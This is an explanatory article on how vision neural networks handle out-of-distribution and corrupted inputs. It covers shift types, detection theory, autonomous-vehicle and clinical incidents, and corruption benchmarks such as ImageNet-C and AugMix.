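# Robustness of neural networks to anomalous inputs and the safety of deployed vision systems

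## What counts as an anomalous input to a vision model?

Most computer vision systems use neural networks, programs with a very large set of adjustable numbers that engineers fit to a fixed collection of pictures. In use, a network receives pictures from outside that collection, such as a road in fog, a scan from a new machine, or an object that has no name in the training labels. An anomalous input is one that differs from the training data in a way that may make the model fail. Robustness researchers measure how networks behave on such inputs and look for ways to catch failures before a car or a clinic acts on them.

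### Training, testing and confidence

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Take an animal classifier with the labels dog, cat and horse. Its designers collect thousands of labelled photographs, and for each one the network computes a number per label, called a logit. A training procedure adjusts the network, a little at a time, so that the logit of the correct label rises relative to the others. The softmax formula then turns the logits z into figures that look like probabilities:

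softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax converts a classifier's logits into shares that always add up to 100%. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 for dog, cat and horse become 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the largest share is the softmax confidence. Nothing is left over for "none of these". The shares depend only on the differences between logits, so the much lower logits 0, −3 and −4 give the same percentages. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the premise behind this design the closed-set assumption, under which a classifier of cats and dogs works as if no other classes existed.

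High confidence is weak evidence that an image resembles the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and then fed it random noise. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%. This is partly because softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns small differences between them into large differences between probabilities. Confidence still helped distinguish digits from noise, since the digit scored higher in about 90% of random pairings of a digit with a noise image.

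Designers judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set of photographs held back from training. That score predicts accuracy in use only if the pictures in use come from the same source. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* calls this condition the IID assumption: training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, which sets how often each kind of example appears. The same book's *Environment and Distribution Shift* states that learning a robust classifier is impossible without any assumption linking the two sources. For example, the names "dog" and "cat" could swap while the photographs stayed the same, and no amount of training on the old names would help.

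Images are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same kind of data as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The term OOD means little unless it is accompanied by a description of how the images differ from the training data.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

A blurred photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift, because it looks unlike the training photographs but its correct label, "dog", is still on the animal classifier's list. A photograph of a fox is an example of semantic shift, because no label on the list fits it, even if it is as sharp and well lit as any training photograph. A photograph of gravel also has no fitting label, and it looks unlike anything in the training set.

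*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines covariate shift and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, P(x), the probability of an image x, changes between training and test, while P(y|x), the probability that x has label y, stays fixed. Under semantic shift, the training and test sets have no labels in common. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, so one image, such as a blurred fox, can differ from the training data on both.

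Whether a picture represents covariate shift or semantic shift depends on the classifier's labels. Suppose the training photographs include no borzois. A photograph of a borzoi is then covariate shift for a classifier with the label "dog", but semantic shift for a breed classifier that has no label "borzoi".

It is harder to decide when a perturbed image counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) than when an image of a new object does. A dinosaur is plainly OOD for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) considers images under growing perturbation, where accuracy falls gradually and it is unclear at which step the images become OOD. One proposal is to count a set of images as OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold that the user picks, but this doesn't determine whether a single image is OOD. Enough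 blur also makes a dog and a horse indistinguishable. P(y|x) has then changed as well, so the perturbation no longer meets the formal condition for covariate shift, which requires P(y|x) to stay the same.

Writers use the term "covariate shift" differently. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates it with photographs of dogs in training and drawings of dogs in testing, but also applies the term to new classes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat new classes separately, which is more common in work on detection.

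Some changes leave no trace in the image, so they fall outside the idea of an anomalous input. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a mosquito bite, which is of little concern on a European holiday but a possible sign of malaria in parts of Africa. The bite looks the same in both places, so the image alone cannot show that the likely diagnosis has changed.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Researchers call unfamiliar images near-OOD (out-of-distribution) when they are hard to tell from the training data and far-OOD when they are easy to tell from it, but they have not drawn the line in one place. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a shared benchmark for detection, drew it by type of shift. Near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in content, while far-OOD sets also have an obvious difference in appearance. By that rule, if a model were trained on photos of dogs, photos of foxes would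 be near-OOD and photos of gravel would be far-OOD.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept a similar rule for CIFAR-10, counting other small photographs of objects as near-OOD and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, they judged the categories too diverse to sort by meaning, so they sorted the unfamiliar sets by how well existing detectors did on them. This changed how some sets were classified. For example, the nature photographs of iNaturalist are near-OOD for ImageNet in Valdenegro-Toro's table, which follows the first OpenOOD, but far-OOD in version 1.5. Near-OOD for ImageNet in version 1.5 therefore means roughly "hard for the detectors of the time", so the finding that near-OOD images are harder to detect is partly a result of how the sets were sorted.

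### Answering and declining to answer

Under covariate shift, the correct label is still among the model's options, and the model should give it. Researchers call this ability robustness or OOD generalization. Under semantic shift, no available label fits, so the system should flag the image instead. An OOD detector computes a score S(x) for how unfamiliar the image is and flags the image if the score reaches a threshold λ set by the designer. One of the simplest such scores is one minus the softmax confidence.

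On the usual view, a detector that flags the blurred dog along with the fox has made a mistake. *COOkeD* (2025) treats covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to label them. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, where they expect a model to reject anything that departs from its training data. A hospital might well prefer a model that flags a blurred scan to one that guesses. So the correct behaviour on covariate shift depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which can't be determined from the image alone.

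Researchers in several neighbouring fields study closely related problems under other names. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group and detects inputs that differ from it in appearance or content. Novelty detection detects only new classes. Open-set recognition also requires the system to label the known classes correctly, which makes it nearly the same task as OOD detection. Outlier detection has no separate training stage and identifies the unusual members of a complete dataset.

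### A formal definition, and what happens when the data overlap

Zhang and colleagues found no general mathematical definition of OOD data in earlier work and proposed one. Let p_ID(x, y) be the density of image–label pairs in the reference data and p_OOD(x, y) their density in the new data. The new distribution is OOD if, for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a region D of image–label pairs such that

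∫_D p_OOD(x, y) dx dy > δ, and ∫_D p_ID(x, y) dx dy < ε for every ε > 0.

In words, we can choose a region that contains any share of the new data short of all of it, and practically none of the old data. (Strictly, the region must contain none of the old data, because it is chosen before ε.) The paper's example is a car image compared with a dataset of animals, in which a car with the label "car" never occurs. Foxes and gravel qualify in the same way.

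Suppose the two sources overlap, and a camera sends the classifier a stream in which half the pictures are dogs, cats and horses exactly like those in training and half are foxes. For δ = 0.4, the foxes alone make a suitable region. For δ = 0.6, they are not enough because they make up only half of the stream, so the region must also include more than a tenth of the stream from the familiar half. That is more than a fifth of the reference distribution, so the condition fails and the stream does not count as OOD, even though half its pictures have no valid label. The definition suits a source that contains only unfamiliar pictures, but a deployed system mostly receives mixtures and has to judge each picture separately.

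*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats test data as a mixture of familiar images and an unknown share π of unfamiliar ones. The images themselves can also overlap, which is a harder problem, because some photos of foxes look much like photos of dogs. The definition in OpenOOD v1.5 applies to pairs of images and labels, so a doglike picture with the true label "fox" counts as unfamiliar, but a detector receives only the picture.

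Fang and colleagues define overlap as a set of images where familiar and unfamiliar data both have positive density. They prove that detection is not learnable if such an overlap exists and if error-free rules exist for the familiar data and for the unfamiliar data taken separately. No algorithm's error then approaches the best attainable on every mixture as its training data grow. Intuitively, whichever way a detector classifies an image in the overlap, it is wrong for one of the two groups, and the better choice depends on π, about which the training data contain no information. Their theory makes detection learnable for far-OOD images, when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both label and style, but they still advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

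The usual benchmarks are a poor guide to how often the bad case arises in practice, because they take familiar and unfamiliar images from separate datasets. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) built a test called adjacent OOD, which randomly splits the labels of a single dataset into known and unknown. With photographs of faces, the unfamiliar images show similar faces with expressions left out of training. In one example, a network trained without labels responded only weakly to the eyebrows and mouth, and the detector built on it failed. The paper also proves that nobody can guarantee that a system in the real world will never meet such overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

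The definition also makes the blurred dog OOD if the training source yields no blurred photographs, because the pair of a blurred dog and the label "dog" then has zero density in the reference data. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless count a blurry dog as in-distribution, since "dog" is one of the classifier's labels. Their benchmark in effect uses a simpler rule, under which an image is OOD when its true label is not among the classifier's labels.

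### Natural corruption and deliberate attack

"Robustness" also has a meaning in computer security. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced the ImageNet-C test set of artificially degraded photographs, set the two meanings side by side. Let f be the classifier and D the source of clean image–label pairs. Let c be a corruption such as fog, blur or sensor noise, drawn from a set C with roughly its real-world frequency. Corruption robustness is

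E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

the accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over corruptions. Adversarial robustness is

min_{‖r‖ₚ < b} P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(x + r) = y ),

where r is a change to the pixel values and b a small limit on its size. The minimum stands for an opponent who searches for the most damaging change within the limit and tailors it to this particular classifier. (As printed, the formula has one r for all images; attackers usually compute a fresh one for each.)

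A classifier's average accuracy can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. Suppose ten corruptions are equally common, and a classifier is right 90% of the time under nine of them and 10% of the time under the tenth. Its average accuracy is 82%, and its worst-case accuracy is 10%. The average also depends on how common each corruption is, so if fog is rare, even very poor accuracy in fog barely lowers it. The subject here is robustness to natural corruptions and the detection of unfamiliar objects, not deliberate attacks, which have a separate literature.

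A deployed model is one part of a larger system. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers designed the system for, such as road type, weather and light. A runtime monitor checks the model in operation and raises an alarm when nobody should rely on the model's output. The fallback is what the system does after an alarm, such as slowing, stopping or handing over to a person. In their survey of detection, Yang and colleagues say a self-driving car should issue a warning and hand control to the driver when it encounters a scene or object absent from its training.

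## How have unfamiliar inputs led to failures in deployed vision systems?

An anomalous input leads to harm through a chain of events. The input occurs, such as low sun shining straight into a car's camera. The model makes a dangerous error, such as missing the vehicle ahead. Then either nothing notices the error, or something notices it but no fallback acts in time. Let r be the number of such inputs per mile and e the probability of a dangerous error on each. Let n be the probability that a monitor or a person notices the error, and f the probability that the fallback then works in time. The rate of harm per mile is

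r × e × (1 − n × f).

Suppose a car meets one such input every 10,000 miles and errs dangerously on 1% of them, and n and f are both 90%. Then 19% of the dangerous errors get through, which is one harmful event per 5.3 million miles. Even with a perfect monitor, 10% would get through, because the fallback fails 10% of the time. The values may also depend on one another. Glare that hides a vehicle from the model can also keep the monitor from detecting the error, so a value of n measured on everyday errors may be too high for errors in glare.

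### Rare events in a large fleet

At one event per 5.3 million miles, a person who drives 13,000 miles a year would expect one about every 400 years. In October 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was driving about two million miles a week, which at this rate means about 20 events a year. If events are independent, the chance of at least one in M miles is 1 − exp(−M × rate). That gives 78% for four weeks of the fleet's driving, but only 17% for a test programme of a million miles. A fault this rare can therefore easily go undetected in testing and then occur every few weeks in service.

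The mileage figure comes from *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in which the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after a press report of a single incident in Atlanta. The agency judged from the fleet's high mileage that similar incidents had very likely already happened. Two months later, Waymo reported 12 traffic citations for the same behaviour between 25 September and 14 November in a defect report, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). If the fleet kept driving at its October pace, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles.

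### A pedestrian whom the software never identified

On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

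The car, a modified Volvo, carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown, and used the label to help predict where the object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Each time an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

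| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
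| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, but it didn't brake hard. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second pause before any emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. After the pause, the car would brake at its full permitted force only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

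A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the changing labels left the car too little room to stop within Uber's own braking limits. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away.

The main fallback was the operator in the driver's seat, who looked down towards a phone from about six seconds before impact until about one second before it. The NTSB judged this failure to monitor to be the probable cause, and Uber's weak safety culture a contributing factor. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off, because its radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided a collision in 17 of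 them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

It is unclear how far the input in the Uber case was unfamiliar in the sense of being missing from the training data. Uber's fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times, and "pedestrian" was one of the system's labels, so the case isn't a clear example of semantic shift. The investigators blamed a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system also used radar and lidar to assign labels, so the whole perception system failed rather than only a camera network.

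Detecting an unfamiliar object helps only if the rest of the system responds to it safely. Uber's software could label an unknown object "other", which an ordinary softmax classifier cannot do. But the planning software treated these objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

### Alerts that came too late

Glare, fog and airborne dust produce covariate shift, in which the image of the vehicle ahead changes or disappears although the correct label is still "vehicle". Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, includes a runtime monitor that Tesla calls degradation detection. It is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

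NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after the company had reported four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine, one of them fatal (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the system that monitors camera visibility either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. In these cases both the model and its monitor failed, leaving drivers little or no time to step in. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

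Tesla started work on an updated monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. The company estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been in the cars at the time, though "affected" could mean an earlier warning rather than an avoided collision. In its opening summary for the engineering analysis, NHTSA extended its concern to the updated monitor and listed six more recent incidents to examine. It also suspected that crashes were undercounted, because gaps in Tesla's data had prevented a uniform search for them.

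Tesla defends the use of cameras alone. It removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated Chinese article, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that relying on one kind of sensor is less dangerous than using two that can disagree, because the software then has to work out which to trust. Tesla also tried a high-precision radar in some cars but dropped it, on the grounds that it added more noise than useful signal. In April 2025 the company said that a technique it calls direct photon counting had eliminated the problem of glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the updated monitor or which cars had it.

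The Tempe crash gives some support to the argument about conflicting sensors. Radar detected the woman first and estimated her speed, but the software treated her as a new object when lidar gave her a different label. But Uber responded by changing how it combined the sensors and by keeping an object's history when its label changed. The opposing argument is that different sensors tend to fail in different conditions, so a car with only cameras has no other sensor to rely on when glare degrades them all. The nine crashes can't show which argument is right, because nobody has compared them with the miles FSD drove in fog and glare, or with similar cars that have radar.

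The investigation has not yet led to a recall or a finding that the system is safe. The agency demanded more internal records from Tesla in July 2026, and on 5 December 试驾备忘录 still described the debate over cameras and radar as unresolved.

### When the fallback itself goes wrong

Software or a person also has to choose the fallback, often from the same uncertain evidence. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. The robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, and it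 slowed only slightly in the fraction of a second before it hit her.

The serious perception errors came after the impact. Exponent's review, as reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, lists three: the software lost track of the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. It classified the event as a side collision, for which the programmed response was to pull over, so the car moved off and dragged her 20 feet instead of making an emergency stop. She survived with serious injuries.

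Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision with another car but dangerous when a person is under the vehicle. The safety of this fallback therefore depended on the car's perception when the situation was least like ordinary driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the incident, partly because, according to the department, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting.

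Referring doubtful cases to a person does not remove the risk of error. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the software then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. This happened in clear daylight and did not cause a crash. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. The software had referred a doubtful case to a human, as designers of monitors usually want, and the human made the error.

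### Seeing the hazard and driving on

The Atlanta incident and the 12 citations had a different cause, which Waymo described in its December 2025 recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 a software update changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. After the update, some cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo reported no collisions and finished installing a correction on 17 November.

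Flooded roads exposed a similar gap. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. In the formula above, this lowers r, the number of dangerous inputs the cars meet, but doesn't improve how well they handle one.

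A better detector of unfamiliar images would probably not have prevented either failure, since the software had already detected the bus or the water. A school bus is also hardly an anomalous input. Both were failures of planning, and such failures limit how much improving vision alone can increase safety.

The school-bus correction did not end the incidents. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the company finished installing the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replied that it had received no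 school-bus citation since March 2026. That may reflect improvement, though schools are closed for part of that period and not every violation leads to a citation. The January case in Austin shows one reason the incidents continued. The recall corrected the rule about holding up buses, but the car in Austin moved because a remote worker gave a wrong answer.

### Where the cause remains open

Failures in freeway construction zones are harder to classify. In July 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after 13 entries into such zones, six in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is fairly clear about the Phoenix entries, where the cars did not recognise the signs closing the ramps. Those cars failed to detect the signs, or at least to interpret them.

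In the Bay Area, Waymo's cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. If the software recognised the zone but ranked another hazard above it, the fault was in planning, not vision. If it did not recognise the zone, vision failed, and a detector of unfamiliar scenes might have helped. Waymo's update addressed both possibilities, so it is still unclear whether vision failed. Every driverless car in the fleet had the update by 29 June.

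The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California barred the company's cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its November recall for closed lanes covered all 4,488 vehicles and relied on that suspension until engineers could finish a software remedy. Waymo said only that a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it in "unusual circumstances", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. That description fits a failure of recognition or planning equally well.

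The second recall that month concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. According to Rivers, the cars failed to stay stopped for officers' signals. They had presumably stopped first, which suggests that their software had registered something. The software might still have misread the gesture, or read it correctly but given priority to a green light.

### The comparison with human drivers

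Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these recalls might suggest. According to the company's latest figure, from September 2026 and cited by Rivers, its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The recalls barely affect this figure because Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour or the closed-lane incidents, even though driving past children or road workers is dangerous.

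A robotaxi fleet can also be safer than human drivers overall but more dangerous in one unusual condition. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 serious crashes and the fleet has five. Suppose too that 0.1% of the miles involve a condition in which people crash at their usual rate and the robotaxis crash ten times as often as people. In that condition, people would have 0.1 crashes and the robotaxis would have one. The fleet would still have 95% fewer serious crashes overall, but a fifth of its crashes would occur in 0.1% of its miles. The overall rate is more useful to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver, while the incident reports are more useful to an engineer deciding which condition to fix or exclude next.

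### Rejecting too many images

A system can also fail by rejecting too many inputs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) studied a Google system used in 11 clinics in Thailand to check photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The system had performed about as well as specialists in earlier tests, and its designers had set it to reject any photograph too poor to grade instead of guessing.

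In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Nurses often took the photographs in ordinary rooms because only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that they could darken to let patients' pupils widen. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could read the photograph and saw no sign of disease. For some patients, that meant a long journey and time off work.

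These photographs were anomalous inputs of the covariate kind. The system detected them, but they were frequent, and rejections burdened patients. When every patient with a rejected image must be referred, a more cautious threshold sends more healthy people to hospital, while a looser one raises the risk of a missed diagnosis. Better lighting would have reduced rejections without this tradeoff.

On the road, the corresponding error is braking unnecessarily. Uber introduced its one-second pause to prevent this, with the result seen in Tempe. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). How many false alarms a system can tolerate depends on how rare real dangers are and how much harm each kind of error does.

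## How much accuracy do vision models lose on degraded or unusual images?

In the formula for the rate of harm, e is the probability that a model errs dangerously on an anomalous input. Robustness benchmarks measure a simpler quantity, the share of unusual images that a classifier labels wrongly. They test covariate shift, so every image has a correct label among the classifier's categories. Most well-known benchmarks are based on ImageNet and its 1,000 categories.

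### ImageNet-C and corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by using software to degrade the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set in 15 ways. Three methods add noise, four add blur, such as that from a moving camera, and four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in daylight. The other four change the contrast, stretch parts of the picture, pixelate it or compress it as a JPEG. They applied each method at five levels of severity, so every photograph appears in 75 degraded versions.

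The two researchers asked others not to train on these corruptions, because they wanted to measure how well a network performs on kinds of corruption that were not in its training data. They supplied four extra corruptions, such as mud or rain on the lens, for use in developing methods.

Let E_{s,c} be the share of images a network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. Let A_{s,c} be the same share for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The corruption error (CE) is

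CE_c = Σₛ E_{s,c} / Σₛ A_{s,c},

and the mean over the 15 corruptions is the mCE. Suppose a new network gets 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of images wrong as fog thickens, while AlexNet gets 62%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 98% wrong. The sums are 300 and 400, so the network's CE for fog is 75%.

Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for the fact that some corruptions are much harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet is wrong on 92.3% of images with impulse noise (scattered pixels of the wrong colour) but on only 56.5% of images with altered brightness. After the division, a network that makes a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet scores 75% on either corruption. AlexNet is used by convention, and any other reference network would do. Because the mCE is measured relative to the reference network's errors, it is not an error rate and can exceed 100%.

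A network can have a low CE just because it was better to begin with. The relative CE removes each network's error on clean images first:

Relative CE_c = Σₛ (E_{s,c} − E_clean) / Σₛ (A_{s,c} − A_clean).

If the new network is wrong on 24% of clean images and AlexNet on 44%, the fog example gives (300 − 120) / (400 − 220), or 100%. Fog raises both networks' error rates by the same number of percentage points, even though the new one makes fewer errors at every severity.

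### What the test showed in 2019

The real results were much like this example. ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, was wrong on 23.9% of clean images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Its mCE was 76.7, but its relative mCE was 105.0. Multiplying ResNet-50's scores by AlexNet's published error rates gives an error rate of about 61% on the corrupted images. That is a loss of 37 percentage points, compared with 35 for AlexNet. ResNet-50's error rate ranged from about 32% under altered brightness to 77% under impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

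Relative mCE can make weak networks look more robust than they are, though, because error rates can't exceed 100% and a network that already makes many mistakes on clean images has less accuracy to lose. That limit probably improved AlexNet's score under heavy noise, but it can't explain the whole result. When the test stretched parts of the picture, AlexNet misclassified only 64.6% of images, and ResNet-50 still lost 46% more accuracy than AlexNet did.

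Some designs did improve robustness. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. DenseNet-121 did slightly worse than ResNet-50 on clean images but better on corrupted ones, with an mCE of 73.4.

At severity 5, the highest level, damage to the images may make some errors unavoidable. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves this level out because the damage often hides the object, which makes classification impractical. Probably no classifier can therefore get a perfect score on ImageNet-C.

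### Unstable answers on nearly identical images

A camera on a car or robot supplies a stream of similar frames, and a network may change its answer from one frame to the next, much as Uber's software kept changing its label before the Tempe crash. ImageNet-P measures this kind of instability by turning each still photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames in which the picture gradually changes. It uses ten types of perturbation, including brightening, rotating and sliding the picture sideways.

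The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different labels. For m sequences of n frames,

FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ f(x_{i,j}) ≠ f(x_{i,j−1}) ],

where j runs from 2 to n and the bracket counts 1 for a change of label and 0 otherwise. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 neighbouring pairs. If the label goes from "dog" to "horse" and back once, the flip probability is 2/30, or 6.7%. Frames with random noise have no natural order, so for them the test compares each frame with the clean original. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and the mean over the ten perturbations is the mFR.

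ResNet-50 had an mFR of 58.0, so it was steadier than AlexNet. But when the picture gradually changed size, the smaller ResNet-18 still switched labels about once every six frames (15.6%). The flip rate ignores whether the labels are correct, so a network that labelled every image "dog" would score zero. Real networks can also be steadier than others but less accurate. VGG-19, an older design, had a better mFR than ResNet-18 but a worse mCE.

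### Training on mixed images

The obvious remedy is to train on foggy and noisy pictures, but networks tend to memorise the particular corruptions they train on and still fail on others. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, used random variety instead. For each training photograph, their method builds three altered copies by applying one to three random operations to each, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colours. It averages the copies with random weights wᵢ and then blends the average with the original in a random proportion m:

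x_augmix = m·x + (1 − m)·Σᵢ wᵢ·chainᵢ(x).

The blending keeps the object recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can distort the image too much. The researchers removed every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, so the network had not seen the benchmark's corruptions before testing.

The method makes two such blends of each photograph and trains the network to treat all three versions alike. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the network's probabilities for the original and the two blends, and M their average. Training minimises

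L(p₀, y) + λ · ⅓ (KL[p₀‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M]).

L is the usual penalty for a wrong label, and λ sets the weight of the second term. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second term is zero when the three predictions match and grows as they diverge.

Training with AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4 and its mean flip rate (mFR) from 57.2 to 37.4. Its error on clean images also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. The right baseline for the mCE is 80.6, the score of the team's own ResNet-50, rather than the 76.7 scored by the ResNet-50 in the original benchmark. The raw error rate on corrupted images fell from about 64% to about 54%, which is a large gain for a change in training alone, but the network still mislabelled more than half of those images.

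Most of the benefit seems to come from more varied training images. On the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption test, one network had an error of 26.9% with ordinary training. Applying random chains of operations to the training images cut the error to 17.0%, mixing several chains cut it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term cut it to 11.2%. Combining AugMix with pictures repainted in artistic styles lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C further, to 64.9, but raised the error on clean images to 25.2%.

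### Photographs and drawings that nobody altered

A model's accuracy on photographs with digitally added fog may not predict its accuracy in real fog, let alone on objects in unusual positions, such as a chair lying on its side. Four other test sets use pictures that people found or made without digital corruption, all labeled with classes that ImageNet classifiers are trained to recognize.

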